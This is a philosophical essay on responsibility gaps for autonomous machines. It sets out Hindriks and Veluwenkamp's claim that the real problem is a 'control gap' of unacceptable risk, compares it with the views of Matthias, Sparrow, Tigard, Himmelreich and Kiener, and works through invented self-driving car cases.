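# Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp on control gaps, and their rivals in the debate on responsibility for autonomous machines

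## What a responsibility gap is supposed to be

A responsibility gap occurs when an artificial agent, such as a self-driving car or a robot weapon, does something that calls for blame, but no human is to blame for it. Philosophers have disagreed for two decades about whether such cases exist. Andreas Matthias named the idea in 2004, writing about machines that learn, and Robert Sparrow applied it to autonomous weapons in 2007. In *The risks of autonomous machines*, Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp (2023) argued that there are no responsibility gaps and that the real problem is a "control gap", in which a machine exposes other people to more risk than is morally acceptable. The argument they reject is about control and foresight, and it starts from ordinary machines.

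### Matthias on machines that learn

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, begins with the way people usually divide responsibility for a device. The operator is responsible for what happens while the device works as its manufacturer specified, and the manufacturer is responsible if the device has a construction flaw. The operating manual describes what the device will do, which transfers control of it, and therefore responsibility, to the operator. Matthias applies this even to candles. Someone who burns the house down while using a candle in the normal way is fully responsible for the fire. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because no one's understanding of how to use a candle includes the possibility that it will explode.

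This practice rests on the principle that responsibility requires control, and that control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose on the basis of them. Matthias imagines a NASA technician on Earth who steers a vehicle through a sandstorm on Mars, with radio signals that take 20 minutes to arrive. The vehicle falls into a hole. Matthias thinks that nobody is responsible for this and that society bears the cost.

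Matthias then changes the example so that the vehicle steers itself. It stores pictures of the ground it has crossed, with an estimate of how hard each crossing was, and judges new ground by comparing it with those records. It falls into a hole again. The technician gave no command that sent it there. The programmer can reply that the algorithm was suitable and correctly written, and that the vehicle relied on experience it gathered after landing. Matthias also gives examples set on Earth. A lift that adapts to the traffic in its building leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, at great expense to the firm. A robot pet learns that galloping saves its battery, and runs into a small child.

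In each case the maker no longer specifies the machine's behaviour directly. A conventional programmer writes every statement and can inspect and correct it. What a neural network has learned is stored in a matrix of numerical weights that nobody can read off directly, so the maker has to test it from outside. Reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and error while in use, reduces the maker's control further, because the system learns partly through errors and the maker has to permit them. Matthias concluded that there is a growing class of machine actions over which nobody has enough control to take responsibility for them, and that blaming the maker or the operator anyway would be unjust. He thought that society could not do without these machines, and that moral practice and the law would have to deal with the gap.

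Matthias sets aside two important points in footnotes. He grants that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling adaptive lifts without proper warnings, but calls this a different point. He also grants that one can predict a learning machine's behaviour statistically, but finds this no help, since a good average does not rule out an error in the case at hand. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp build on roughly these two points: how risky a machine is overall, and who let it be that risky.

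### Sparrow on weapons that choose their targets

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an atrocity in which an aircraft directed by an artificial intelligence deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft made no targeting error and its orders were clear. It had reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, but they do not justify the act. A human who did this would face a war crimes charge, so Sparrow asks who should face one when a machine does it.

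The programmers can be blamed if they were negligent. If they were not, Sparrow gives them two defences. They may have warned the military that the system could attack the wrong people, in which case whoever deploys it takes on the risk. More importantly, a system that learns can make choices its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged, and blaming the programmers for those choices would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

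That seems to leave the commanding officer. An officer who orders artillery fire accepts that shells may land off target, and armed forces would like to treat autonomous weapons the same way. Sparrow accepts this approach for weapons that are merely unpredictable, but not for weapons that really select their own targets, because the officer's orders then influence what the weapon does without determining it. Blaming the machine itself makes sense only if punishing it does, and punishment requires a capacity to suffer in a way that would move us. Sparrow saw no such capacity in any existing or planned weapon.

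Unlike Matthias, Sparrow concludes that using the machines would be unethical. He argues that a just war requires someone to be responsible for the deaths in it, partly out of respect for the enemy. He accepts that some deaths in war are accidents for which nobody is responsible, but he objects to a weapon that would make it typical for nobody to be responsible.

The step about the commander is the least secure. Sparrow supports it by comparing the weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough that the adults who send them into battle do not control them, but not mature enough to bear responsibility themselves. The example can also support the opposite conclusion. Lauwaert and Oimann (2025) use it in *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* and expect most people to hold the officer who enlisted the child responsible for the civilians the child kills.

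### What blame requires

Both arguments rely on conditions that a person must meet to deserve blame. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, a sequel to their 2023 paper, give the usual three:

- Moral agency. The person can recognise moral reasons and act on them, which is why nobody blames a baby for pulling hair. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks call this ability moral control; the 2023 paper has "guidance control".
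- Causal control. The person performed the action or caused the result. Someone who resolves to kill the king, but finds that another assassin has fired first, did not kill him.
- Knowledge. The person knew that the act was wrong or would have unacceptable results, or should have known. A driver who runs a red light in ignorance of the rule is still to blame, because drivers have a duty to know it.

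Lauwaert and Oimann, who give the examples of the assassin and the red light, use another to question how much control blame requires. A woman with epilepsy drives despite knowing that she might have a seizure, has one, and injures a cyclist. She had no control over the car during the seizure, but Lauwaert and Oimann hold her responsible because she knowingly took the risk. If they are right, losing control of a running machine does not by itself clear the people who started it. Matthias and Sparrow would then have to base more of their argument on foresight.

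Even when someone seems to meet all three conditions, one of three kinds of defeater can remove the blame. A justification is a weightier obligation, as when a man breaks his promise to help a friend move house because his mother needs urgent care. He does nothing wrong. With an excuse, the act is still wrong, but something in the situation clears the person of blame, as when a driver has a sudden dizzy spell that she had no reason to expect. An exemption covers people who lack enough moral control, such as young children. Drunkenness does not excuse a drunk driver, because the blame traces back to the earlier decision to drive drunk. This kind of indirect blame is important to Hindriks and Veluwenkamp's argument.

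People also use "responsibility" to mean things other than blame. Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, is concerned with answerability. A person is answerable when others can rightly ask her to explain and justify what she did. A lorry driver who runs over a child through sheer bad luck deserves no blame, but in Kiener's view the parents may still demand an answer from him. Legal liability is another kind of responsibility. Under strict liability, a court can order a person to pay compensation whatever she intended or knew, even if she can show that she took due care.

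Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, similarly distinguish culpability from the everyday duty to answer other people's why-questions, and they place Matthias's problem under culpability. Matthias himself used the term "responsibility" more loosely. He applied it both to being able to explain oneself and to being a proper object of resentment, and he mostly treated moral and legal responsibility together. For Hindriks and Veluwenkamp, the gap concerns blame alone, so a payment from the manufacturer's insurer would not close it.

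### The two-clause definition

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks also sort the parties involved. A minimal agent has goals and decides for itself but cannot respond to moral reasons. A moral agent can, and is therefore open to blame. They treat autonomous machines as minimal agents for most purposes, while noting that some philosophers disagree. On the human side, operators contribute directly to what an artificial agent does, as the pilot of a remote-controlled drone does. Enablers are the designers, engineers, manufacturers and regulators who make its actions possible without operating it. A fully autonomous machine has enablers and no operators, so the person who would traditionally come first in line for blame is missing. (Sparrow's commander, who sends the weapon out but does not pick its targets, fits neither group very neatly.)

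Veluwenkamp and Hindriks restate the definition from their 2023 paper. A responsibility gap exists if and only if "an artificial agent did something for which blame is fitting" and "no human being can be blamed for it".

When a storm destroys a house although everyone took reasonable precautions, nobody is to blame, but there is no responsibility gap, because blame was never fitting. Da Silva (2024) says in *Responsibility Gaps*, a survey of the debate, that all parties accept this about natural disasters. Matthias's first Mars accident seems to be the same kind of case. There is also no gap when someone is to blame but is hard to identify. Lauwaert and Oimann give the example of the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A crew member had left the doors open and gone to sleep, nobody had checked them, and the ship was poorly designed.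 It was very difficult to work out each person's share of the blame, but several people were to blame, so this was no gap in Hindriks and Veluwenkamp's sense.

Other definitions are looser. Da Silva describes a gap as a mismatch between how much responsibility should be assigned according to strong intuitions and how much can be assigned under theories of responsibility, so a gap can exist even where somebody bears part of the responsibility. Johannes Himmelreich defines a gap by comparing the machine with a human being who had done the same thing. The two-clause definition is easier to apply, but if the machine is only a minimal agent and every human has an excuse, it is hard to say whom it would be fitting to blame.

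### Three invented crashes

Three invented cases will make it easier to compare the philosophers. Suppose that 2 fatal crashes per billion kilometres is the most risk a self-driving car may acceptably impose on others. Three models are on the road. All are minimal agents, and nobody on board can take over the driving, so they have enablers but no operators. One car of each model kills a pedestrian.

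The low-risk car has 1 fatal crash per billion kilometres, half the acceptable level. The under-tested car has 6, because its engineers skipped the night tests. The fully tested car also has 6, although its engineers ran every test then known and neither they nor the regulator had reason to suspect a problem.

The fully tested car looks most like a responsibility gap. It is three times as dangerous as is allowed, so the death is hard to dismiss as the ordinary misfortune that people accept as part of traffic, and blame can seem fitting. Yet the engineers, the manufacturer and the regulator can all offer the standard excuse that they did not know and were not at fault for not knowing, and the car itself is exempt from blame. With the low-risk car, one may doubt that blame is called for at all, and with the under-tested car, it is obvious where to look for someone to blame.

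Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's example of a culpability gap is close to the case of the fully tested car. An automated driving system is involved in an avoidable road crash that no individual could have predicted or prevented. Even Lauwaert and Oimann, who deny that loss of control opens a gap, concede that there may be one where the consequences were unforeseeable. But anyone who builds or buys a car knows that it might hit a pedestrian. Nobody could have known that this model would do so three times as often as is acceptable, and it is not obvious which of these two facts a person has to foresee to deserve blame.

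The replies to Matthias and Sparrow address different questions. Friedman, in *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, sorts them by their positions on whether gaps exist, whether they are worrying and whether anyone can close them. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp deny that gaps exist, as does Daniel Tigard in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, and Himmelreich considers whether they exist in the case of military commanders. Maximilian Kiener first asked whether people can close a gap by choosing to take responsibility, in *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?*, and later argued that there is no gap. John Danaher and Peter Königs ask whether a gap would matter. Danaher worries about a "retribution gap", in which people want someone punished but nobody deserves it, while Königs, in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, doubts there is much to fear.

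## Hindriks and Veluwenkamp: no responsibility gap, but a control gap

Hindriks and Veluwenkamp published their view in the journal *Synthese* in 2023 and restated it step by step in *Inquiry* the following year. They think Matthias and Sparrow misread the cases. They argue that some of the harm machines do is nobody's fault, and that the rest is the fault of designers, engineers, manufacturers or regulators, who made their mistakes before the machine did anything.

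The 2024 paper also deals with companies, universities and states, because philosophers who study organisations have a similar debate. David Copp imagined a case where an organisation does wrong but every member involved has an excuse or a justification. Copp found it implausible that nobody was to blame, so he concluded that the organisation itself must be a moral agent. Sparrow, who could not blame the machine, concluded that armies should not use it. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks think both philosophers accepted too quickly that some blame remained.

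### The blame argument

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks give two reasons why people see gaps where there are none. One is that people conclude that somebody deserves blame for a harm without checking for a justification, an excuse or an exemption. If Copp's organisation cannot respond to moral reasons, it is exempt from blame, as a small child is. A strong feeling that someone must be to blame does not make the organisation a moral agent.

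The other reason is that people overlook indirect blame. The drunk driver is the familiar case, but you may also be indirectly to blame for harm that someone else did. If you sabotage another person's car, you may well be to blame for the crash that follows, even though they were driving.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks describe a factory where the safety officers and managers fail to put crucial safety measures in place. A machine breaks down and injures a worker. The staff who run the machine have an excuse because the safety measures were not their job, so the officers and managers are to blame. A self-driving car has no equivalent of the staff, but its engineers are in much the same position as the safety officers.

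Hindriks and Veluwenkamp use this point to answer Philip Pettit's worry that people could exploit responsibility gaps to escape blame. Anyone who deliberately sets up a machine or a company to do wrong on their behalf is indirectly to blame for the result.

The drunk driver and the saboteur both did something wrong earlier. Their cases show that blame can be based on an earlier wrong, but not that there always is one. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks claim only that someone who believes in a responsibility gap has probably overlooked one of their two points. They need another argument to show that such gaps are impossible.

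### The incoherence argument

They had given that argument informally in 2023, and in 2024 they set it out in steps. It begins with the two clauses of their definition of a responsibility gap and derives a contradiction from them:

1. An artificial agent did something for which blame is fitting.
2. No human being can be blamed for it.
3. Whenever blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame.
4. Whenever there is a reason to blame, it is possible to do so.
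5. So whenever blame is fitting, it is possible to blame.
6. So statements 1 and 2 cannot both be true.

The link between fitting blame and a reason to blame depends on how Veluwenkamp and Hindriks use the word "fitting", which limits the argument's scope. Da Silva reports a definition of a responsibility gap by Sebastian Köhler and colleagues that requires only that it *seem* fitting to hold someone to account. Blame can seem fitting when there is no reason to blame anybody, so such gaps can exist without contradiction. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks could fairly reply that such a gap is merely an appearance, which the blame argument explains, but this reply relies on the blame argument rather than on the charge of incoherence.

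Hindriks and Veluwenkamp link having a reason to being able to act on it through the principle that "reason implies can", for which they cite Bart Streumer. This principle is stronger than "ought implies can", because people have reasons to do many things that they are not obliged to do. It is also easier to doubt. A debtor who has gambled away the money cannot repay it, yet it is natural to think that he still has a reason to. Someone who believes in responsibility gaps could similarly say that the victim's family have a reason to blame someone, even though there is no one they can blame. A defender of the principle would answer that the debtor has reason to do only what he still can, such as apologising and paying a little each month.

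A bigger difficulty is that "can be blamed" has two meanings. It can mean that people are able to blame someone, and in that sense anybody can be blamed, even an innocent engineer. It can also mean that someone meets the conditions for deserving blame, and a responsibility gap is defined as a case where no human being can be blamed in this second sense. "Reason implies can" is a principle about what people are able to do, so it shows at most that people are able to blame someone, which is compatible with nobody deserving it.

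The contradiction follows only if Hindriks and Veluwenkamp mean that it is possible to blame someone *who deserves it*. But then statement 4 means that whenever there is a reason to blame, somebody deserves the blame, which is what believers in gaps deny. Oimann and Tollon (2024) argue that a closely related question remains at issue throughout the debate, namely whether being responsible or holding people responsible is more basic.

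The argument also assumes that the machine cannot deserve blame, since statement 2 rules out only human beings. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks say that if an artificial agent is a moral agent, people can close a responsibility gap by blaming it. Blame is then fitting even though no human deserves it, and there is no contradiction. So the argument works, if at all, only for minimal agents.

For minimal agents, a simpler point is more persuasive than the six steps. Blame is always blame of someone. If the car cannot deserve blame and no human being does, it is unclear what it means to call blame fitting. This does not prove that gaps are impossible, but people who believe in them need to explain what it means.

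### Control gaps

Hindriks and Veluwenkamp still see a problem with autonomous machines, which they call a control gap. They say an agent has a control gap exactly when its causal control is less than the moral control it should have or imitate. The word "imitate" covers minimal agents, such as self-driving cars. A self-driving car cannot care about pedestrians, but its makers can build it to behave as if it did.

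How much control is enough depends on the risk to other people. The same software might be good enough for a delivery cart that moves at walking pace but far from adequate for a lorry. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp explain this by comparing a drunk driver with a sober one who has an accident because the sun is in her eyes. The drunk driver has less control than he should, so he exposes others to an unacceptable risk. The sober driver is not to blame, and they infer that her accident, however terrible, falls within the range of acceptable risk. They say that an agent has a control gap if and only if it poses a morally unacceptable risk to others.

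The acceptable level can differ between kinds of agent. People may forgive a human driver for flaws that all humans share, but not a machine for similar flaws that its makers could have removed.

Because control gaps are dangerous, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks propose a "duty of moral control", a duty to prevent or close them. They call it a second-order duty because it requires an agent to be in a position to fulfil its other duties. For example, a driver has a duty not to run people over and a further duty to stay sober enough to avoid doing so. Moral agents have this duty with regard to themselves, while for machines it falls on the enablers. Designers and manufacturers have to make the machine safe enough, and regulators have to decide whether and where people may use it.

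Veluwenkamp and Hindriks also write as if the machine had first-order obligations, which is odd because it cannot respond to moral reasons. It is simpler to say that the enablers must make the car behave as a driver with those obligations would.

Hindriks and Veluwenkamp call a control gap latent when nothing has gone wrong yet. The enablers are already directly to blame for the gap. If it later leads to an accident, they are indirectly to blame for the accident too.

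There are four ways to close a control gap. The most ambitious is to turn the machine into a moral agent, or to restore its moral control if it already is one. If the machine still has operators, designers can give them "meaningful human control", meaning they understand the machine and can step in effectively. Engineers can add safety barriers that prevent accidents or limit the damage. Regulators and industry bodies can change the conditions in which the machine works, for instance by keeping drones away from built-up areas. These last two measures reduce how much control the machine needs rather than giving it more.

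Other philosophers had proposed meaningful human control as a way to close responsibility gaps. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks propose it as a remedy for control gaps instead. Meaningful human control would not help with the three invented cars unless someone redesigned them, because they have no operators.

### Verdicts on the three crashes

The low-risk car has no control gap, because its rate of 1 fatal crash per billion kilometres is below the acceptable rate of 2. If nobody was careless, the pedestrian's death is a blameless accident. The under-tested car has a control gap. Its engineers are to blame for the gap because they skipped the night tests, and they are also indirectly to blame for the death. The gap is latent in cars of that model that have not yet hit anyone.

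The fully tested car is a harder case. It too has 6 fatal crashes per billion kilometres, so it has a control gap. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp write that a machine's control gap "will be due to a failure on the part of its enablers". But here everyone took due care and still missed the problem.

This could easily happen. Suppose the engineers drove the car for 100 million kilometres before selling it. At its true rate, they should expect 0.6 fatal crashes over that distance and would have about a 55% chance of seeing none. At the acceptable rate, that chance would be about 82%. They would therefore learn very little from a clean record about whether the car's true rate was acceptable.

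Hindriks and Veluwenkamp could insist that someone was at fault, perhaps the regulator, for letting a car onto the road before anyone could know how dangerous it was. That will be right in some real cases. But if they said it of every case, they would be blaming people for not knowing what nobody could have found out, and they themselves list "non-culpable ignorance" as an excuse. Alternatively, they could measure a car's risk by what its makers had reason to believe. The fully tested car would then have no control gap, even though it kills three times as many people as is acceptable, and the concept would lose much of its practical use.

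The better answer is that the car has a control gap and nobody is to blame for it. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks allow for this when they say that enablers are to blame "in principle", since an excuse can still clear them. There would be no responsibility gap, because blame would not be fitting. But they would have to give up the claim that a control gap always comes from a failure by the enablers, unless "failure" can mean falling short without being at fault. They would also have to give up the inference they drew from the sober driver, that a blameless accident always falls within acceptable risk, because this death is blameless even though the risk was three times too high.

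On this reading, how risky a car is and whether anyone is to blame are separate questions. The duty of moral control still matters, because the engineers' excuse is only temporary. Once the manufacturer can tell from the crash records how risky the car is, it has to repair the car or take it off the road. If it does neither, it is to blame for the next death.

### Objections to the risk threshold

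Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke (2023) object in *Responsibility Before Freedom* that low risk cannot turn a wrong into an accident. They compare a machine with an employee who makes far fewer mistakes than average. If this employee does something morally wrong, their good record does not make them less responsible for it.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks reply to the journal version of the paper, *Responsibility before freedom* (2025), which was already online in 2024. They take its criticism to be that their view would permit any machine that makes fewer mistakes than humans. They answer that they are not committed to this, because the standard for machines may be higher than for people.

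That reply is about where the threshold should be. The example of the employee raises a different question, which is whether being below the threshold, wherever it is set, settles the question of blame. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks could say the comparison is unfair, since an employee is a moral agent and a car is not. But the objection also applies to the enablers. Suppose an engineer knew that the low-risk car often fails to detect people in wheelchairs and did nothing about it, and the pedestrian it killed was in a wheelchair. The engineer is clearly to blame, even though the car's average is still 1 fatal crash per billion kilometres.

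Veluwenkamp and Hindriks hold that if enablers are to blame, the machine has a control gap. To find one here, they would have to consider the risk to wheelchair users separately. Their definition allows this because it requires the risk to be morally acceptable, and nothing in it makes an acceptable average risk sufficient. Matthias's remark about good averages also suggests considering the risk separately.

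Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke put responsibility on the user, who may be a person, a company or a state. They argue that a machine has no right of its own to act freely in society, so it acts on a right that its user lends it. The user is then responsible in a limited way even if the manufacturer took every care. They compare the user to someone who helps a stranger load a sofa into his car, not knowing that the stranger is stealing it. The helper had no bad intentions and was not reckless, but still has something to answer for. In the case of the fully tested car, this gives them someone to hold responsible where Hindriks and Veluwenkamp may have no one. It is doubtful, though, that the helper deserves blame.

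Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke, drawing on a 2023 overview by Ann-Katrien Oimann, also class Hindriks and Veluwenkamp as "technical solutionists", who treat the responsibility gap as an empirical problem with a technical solution. They object that such views reduce responsibility to causation and leave out the moral question of who is responsible. The label does not fit well, because Hindriks and Veluwenkamp deny that there is a responsibility gap to solve, and they blame enablers for negligence, not simply for being among the causes of a harm. Their remedies for control gaps also include regulation. The label is fair only to the extent that, for a careful manufacturer, much depends on whether the car's risk is below the threshold.

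### Later uses of the terms, and Veluwenkamp's revision

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks engage with only some of their rivals. In their 2024 paper, they argue that Himmelreich wrongly takes human beings as the standard, and they cite Königs, but not Tigard, Danaher or Kiener.

Other writers' uses of Hindriks and Veluwenkamp's work do not always match what the two argued. Da Silva's survey cites the 2023 paper only as the source of a possible gap case, in which self-driving cars make errors that their developers could not reasonably have predicted. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) cites the 2024 paper in a section that treats responsibility gaps as real and explains them by a lack of control.

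Constantinescu (2025), in *Do GenAI avatars open new responsibility gaps?*, correctly lists Hindriks and Veluwenkamp among those who challenge or deny responsibility gaps, but gives "control gap" another meaning. Constantinescu writes about digital or robotic stand-ins for real people that run on generative AI, and says there is a control gap when no one really controls what the stand-in does. An uncontrolled stand-in that harmed nobody and posed no serious risk would have a control gap in this sense but not in Hindriks and Veluwenkamp's. Constantinescu also treats the lack of control as part of what opens a responsibility gap, the kind of inference Hindriks and Veluwenkamp reject.

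In *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, Veluwenkamp (2025) later argued that the current concept of a responsibility gap is defective and should be replaced by two more precise ones. These are an "epistemic responsibility gap", where it is difficult to identify who is to blame, and a "control misalignment", where control is not where it should be.

The joint paper of 2024 had treated such difficulties of identification as obstacles to assigning blame rather than as responsibility gaps. On Veluwenkamp's revised concept, the sinking of the *Herald of Free Enterprise* could count as a gap after all. A control misalignment is closer to the joint papers' control gap. It may be broader, since Veluwenkamp connects it with the right distribution of control, while a control gap is a shortfall in a single agent.

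The wording changed more than the doctrine did. In 2024 Hindriks and Veluwenkamp said that people would be better off without the notion of a responsibility gap, and a year later Veluwenkamp kept the term but gave it a new meaning. A footnote in the joint paper already allows that there are other useful conceptions of responsibility gaps, on which no responsibility is missing. The case of the under-tested car would be an epistemic responsibility gap if nobody could find out who had cancelled the night tests. If everyone involved with the fully tested car has an excuse, that case would not be such a gap, because there would be no culprit to find.

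## Tigard, Himmelreich and Kiener on who is responsible

Hindriks and Veluwenkamp hold that nobody is to blame for the pedestrian's death if everyone involved with the fully tested car has an excuse. Daniel Tigard, Johannes Himmelreich and Maximilian Kiener all doubt that the search for someone responsible should end there. They think being responsible can mean more than being to blame, but they disagree about what else it means.

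### Tigard on the forms of responsibility

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, published online in 2020, Tigard opposes both the pessimists, who want to cut back or halt AI because of the gap, and the optimists, who hope to bridge it. Both assume the gap exists.

Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, sums up Tigard's argument as a dilemma. If people can trace responsibility for the harm to some human being, they can hold that person responsible, and there is no gap. If they can trace it to no one, and the machine is not a fitting target either, then it is a mistake to demand that somebody be responsible, and there is still no gap.

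Tigard thus reached the conclusion of Hindriks and Veluwenkamp's incoherence argument three years before they did, and without the principle that "reason implies can". A believer in gaps will reply that the second case describes a gap, because a machine has killed someone, blame seems called for, and there is nobody to blame. This is the situation that troubled Matthias. Tigard needs to explain why the demand for blame is mistaken and not merely unmet.

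Part of the explanation is that blame is only one way of holding someone responsible. Tigard draws on the philosopher David Shoemaker, who distinguishes attributability, answerability and accountability. Suppose a surgeon leaves a swab inside a patient. Her colleagues may conclude that she is careless, which attributes a character flaw to her. The patient may ask her why it happened, which treats her as answerable. The hospital may reprimand or suspend her, which holds her accountable. *Owning Decisions* (2024) links only accountability with blame and sanctions.

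Tigard calls responsibility a "dynamic and flexible process", and he thinks it can accommodate new technology because it serves broader purposes than giving people what they deserve. We often hold others to account because we want them to learn from a mistake and not repeat it, and "not necessarily because they deserve to suffer", as he writes in a passage that *Find the Gap* (2024) quotes. Tigard's follow-up, *Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem* (2021), gives the example of a careless friend who harms you. You show that you are upset partly to get the friend to apologise and behave differently.

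Practices with that purpose can apply to a manufacturer or a design team. Tigard also suggests that people may appropriately attribute some kinds of responsibility to some machines. Danaher considers this the more controversial part of the view. *Find the Gap* agrees with Tigard about answerability but directs demands for answers to the humans behind a system, because only they can appreciate moral reasons. According to *Should Care Robots Answer?*, answerability includes sincerity and an orientation toward moral standards. A robot that only printed the causes of its behaviour would seem to lack both.

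The appeal to other forms of responsibility mostly fails to address the gap in blame. Engineers can correct a car's software after a crash, and people may call this holding the car to account, but it does not make anyone blameworthy. The appeal can still weaken the impression that blame was called for. If the pedestrian's family mainly want an explanation and a safer car, they can have both without a culprit. The two-case argument does address blame, so the denial of the gap has to rest on that argument alone.

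Tigard should therefore conclude that nobody is to blame in the case of the fully tested car and that there is no gap, although the family may demand answers and changes from the manufacturer. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp agree that nobody is to blame. They disagree with Tigard about the car, which they exempt from blame as a minimal agent, and about risk. Tigard's two-case argument works in the same way however risky a model is, whereas Hindriks and Veluwenkamp also ask whether the car has a control gap.

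### Himmelreich on what a commander controls

In *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, Himmelreich (2019) accepts for the sake of argument Matthias and Sparrow's view that responsibility requires control, but denies that a commander lacks control. His example is a drone ordered to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets. Unlike Sparrow's aircraft, the drone bombs surrendering soldiers because it misidentifies them as legitimate targets.

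On Himmelreich's account, a commander controls an outcome if she can give an order such that the outcome would occur in all relevantly similar situations if she gave it, and in none of them if she did not. One lucky hit does not meet this demanding standard, but a commander can meet it by ordering a reliable weapon to bomb a particular compound at a particular time. She then controls whether the compound is bombed, even though the weapon does the bombing.

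An order to patrol is different. The drone might have attacked another target or none, so the commander does not control whether it bombs these soldiers. She does control what Himmelreich calls a "probabilistic outcome", in which the drone goes out and bombs some target or no target. He sets out the problem as three claims that cannot all be true:

1. The commander does not control this particular bombing.
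2. Responsibility requires control.
3. The commander is responsible for this particular bombing.

Philosophers with a weaker notion of control reject the first claim. Those who trace responsibility back to an earlier act, as Hindriks and Veluwenkamp do with indirect blame, reject the second. Himmelreich rejects the third, holding that the commander is responsible for taking a risk.

To show that this is enough, Himmelreich imagines a killer who uses a machine to kill one of two victims at random. The killer does not control which victim dies, yet he is plainly responsible. But the killer also has bad intentions, which the commander lacks, so Himmelreich adds a mountain rescue. A rescue commander sends rangers to an injured climber, everyone knows the danger, and the climber and one ranger die. The rescue commander may deserve no blame, but people can ask her to answer for the decision. Himmelreich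 thinks foresight is not much of an obstacle either, because anyone can foresee that a weapon will sometimes pick the wrong target, and armed forces would test it and tell commanders how often it fails.

Controlling the probabilistic outcome is just controlling whether the drone goes out, because once it has left, it will either bomb some target or bomb none. Sparrow never denied that the officer decides whether to send it. The random killer is a poor comparison for the commander, because the killer makes sure that somebody dies, while the commander only creates a chance of a wrongful death. Himmelreich can answer that people have to justify risking other people's lives, but he doesn't say how unlikely a result can be and still be part of the risk the commander answers for.

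Himmelreich's own definition of a responsibility gap creates a further difficulty. He proposes that a gap exists if and only if a merely minimal agent does something, "no one is responsible" for it, and a human person who had done it would be responsible. All three conditions seem to hold in the drone case. The drone bombed the soldiers, the commander is responsible for the risk but not for the bombing, and a human who had bombed them would normally be responsible. So there still appears to be a gap, despite the argument against it.

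Himmelreich may have a reply. He suggests that the sentence "the killer is responsible for victim 1's death" may be true because the killer controlled the wider outcome. A similar sentence about the commander could then be true too. But if she is responsible for the bombing in that sense, it is hard to see how much Himmelreich gave up by rejecting the third claim.

Himmelreich writes only about commanders, but his account extends easily to the fully tested car. Whoever decided to sell the car, say the manufacturer's chief executive, takes the commander's place. She controlled whether the model went on the road, and she could foresee that it might hit someone, though not how often. She therefore has to answer for the risk. But Himmelreich makes blame depend on the evidence she had and the duties of her role, so she is not to blame for selling a fully tested car.

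Hindriks and Veluwenkamp disagree with Himmelreich about what a person is responsible for. They hold that negligent enablers are to blame for the death itself, though only indirectly. In Himmelreich's view, the executive is responsible for a gamble, and she would be responsible for one even with the low-risk car.

### The charge of an anthropomorphic mistake

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks adopt Himmelreich's notion of a minimal agent but object to the third clause of his definition, which they think invites an "anthropomorphic mistake". People imagine a human doing what the machine did, work out how much blame that person would deserve, and conclude that the same amount is fitting in the machine's case. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks also find this reasoning in Sparrow's remark about a war crimes charge. They argue that a young child is a better comparison for a minimal agent. Nobody blames young children,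 so it need not be a problem if nobody is to blame for what the machine did.

They are right that the inference is bad. A human bomber would deserve blame because he can respond to moral reasons, which is no evidence about cases where the bomber cannot. Himmelreich noticed a similar problem, remarking in a footnote that his definition also covers animals. If a bear kills a hiker, no one is responsible and a human killer would be, yet few people would see a responsibility gap. Himmelreich took this as a reason to ask whether gaps are a moral problem at all. His opponents assume that they are, and he granted this only for the sake of argument. So the charge applies to people who treat the third clause as evidence that blame is missing, but not to Himmelreich, who used the clause to state an argument he went on to reject.

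The comparison with children also proves less than Veluwenkamp and Hindriks say. When a four-year-old pushes another child down the stairs, people do not blame the four-year-old, but they ask where the adults were, and sometimes the adults are to blame. The example supports indirect blame better than it supports the idea that a lack of blame is not a problem.

A more serious fault in the third clause is that it can be unclear what a human who "did the same" would have done. In the case of the fully tested car, a driver with good eyesight who ran into the pedestrian was probably careless, and would be to blame. But a driver whose eyesight was as poor as the car's sensors, and whose doctors had passed him as fit after every test they knew, would have an excuse. The crash is therefore a responsibility gap if the car is compared with the first driver but not if it is compared with the second,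 and the definition doesn't specify which comparison to use. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks insist that one has to choose the right comparison, and this part of their criticism is correct.

### Kiener on taking responsibility by declaration

In *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?* (2022), Kiener assumes for the sake of argument that some AI systems create responsibility gaps. He asks whether people can close them by making themselves responsible, just as a patient permits an operation simply by consenting.

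The philosophers Champagne and Tonkens proposed in 2015 that a military commander should accept blame and punishment in advance for whatever autonomous weapons later do under her command. Kiener replies that blame requires fault. Accepting blame in advance cannot make it fitting to blame a commander who is not at fault, just as nobody becomes worthy of hatred by announcing that they are, and a commander who is at fault is to blame whether or not she accepted it beforehand.

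Kiener thinks a declaration can create answerability instead, and with it perhaps a duty to apologise and take precautions. He models this on promises. According to the philosopher David Owens, the power to make promises exists because people have an interest in controlling what others owe them. Kiener argues that victims have a similar interest in being owed an explanation, which they can then insist on or waive. Otherwise their injury is treated as a natural misfortune or a matter for the insurance company. The people who built or used the machine also have an interest in being able to meet this need, even after the harm.

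Kiener allows only people who took part in developing or using the system to take responsibility in this way, because a stranger who claimed responsibility for the crash might insult the family. The closer participants were to the harm and the more important their contribution, the more their declaration counts.

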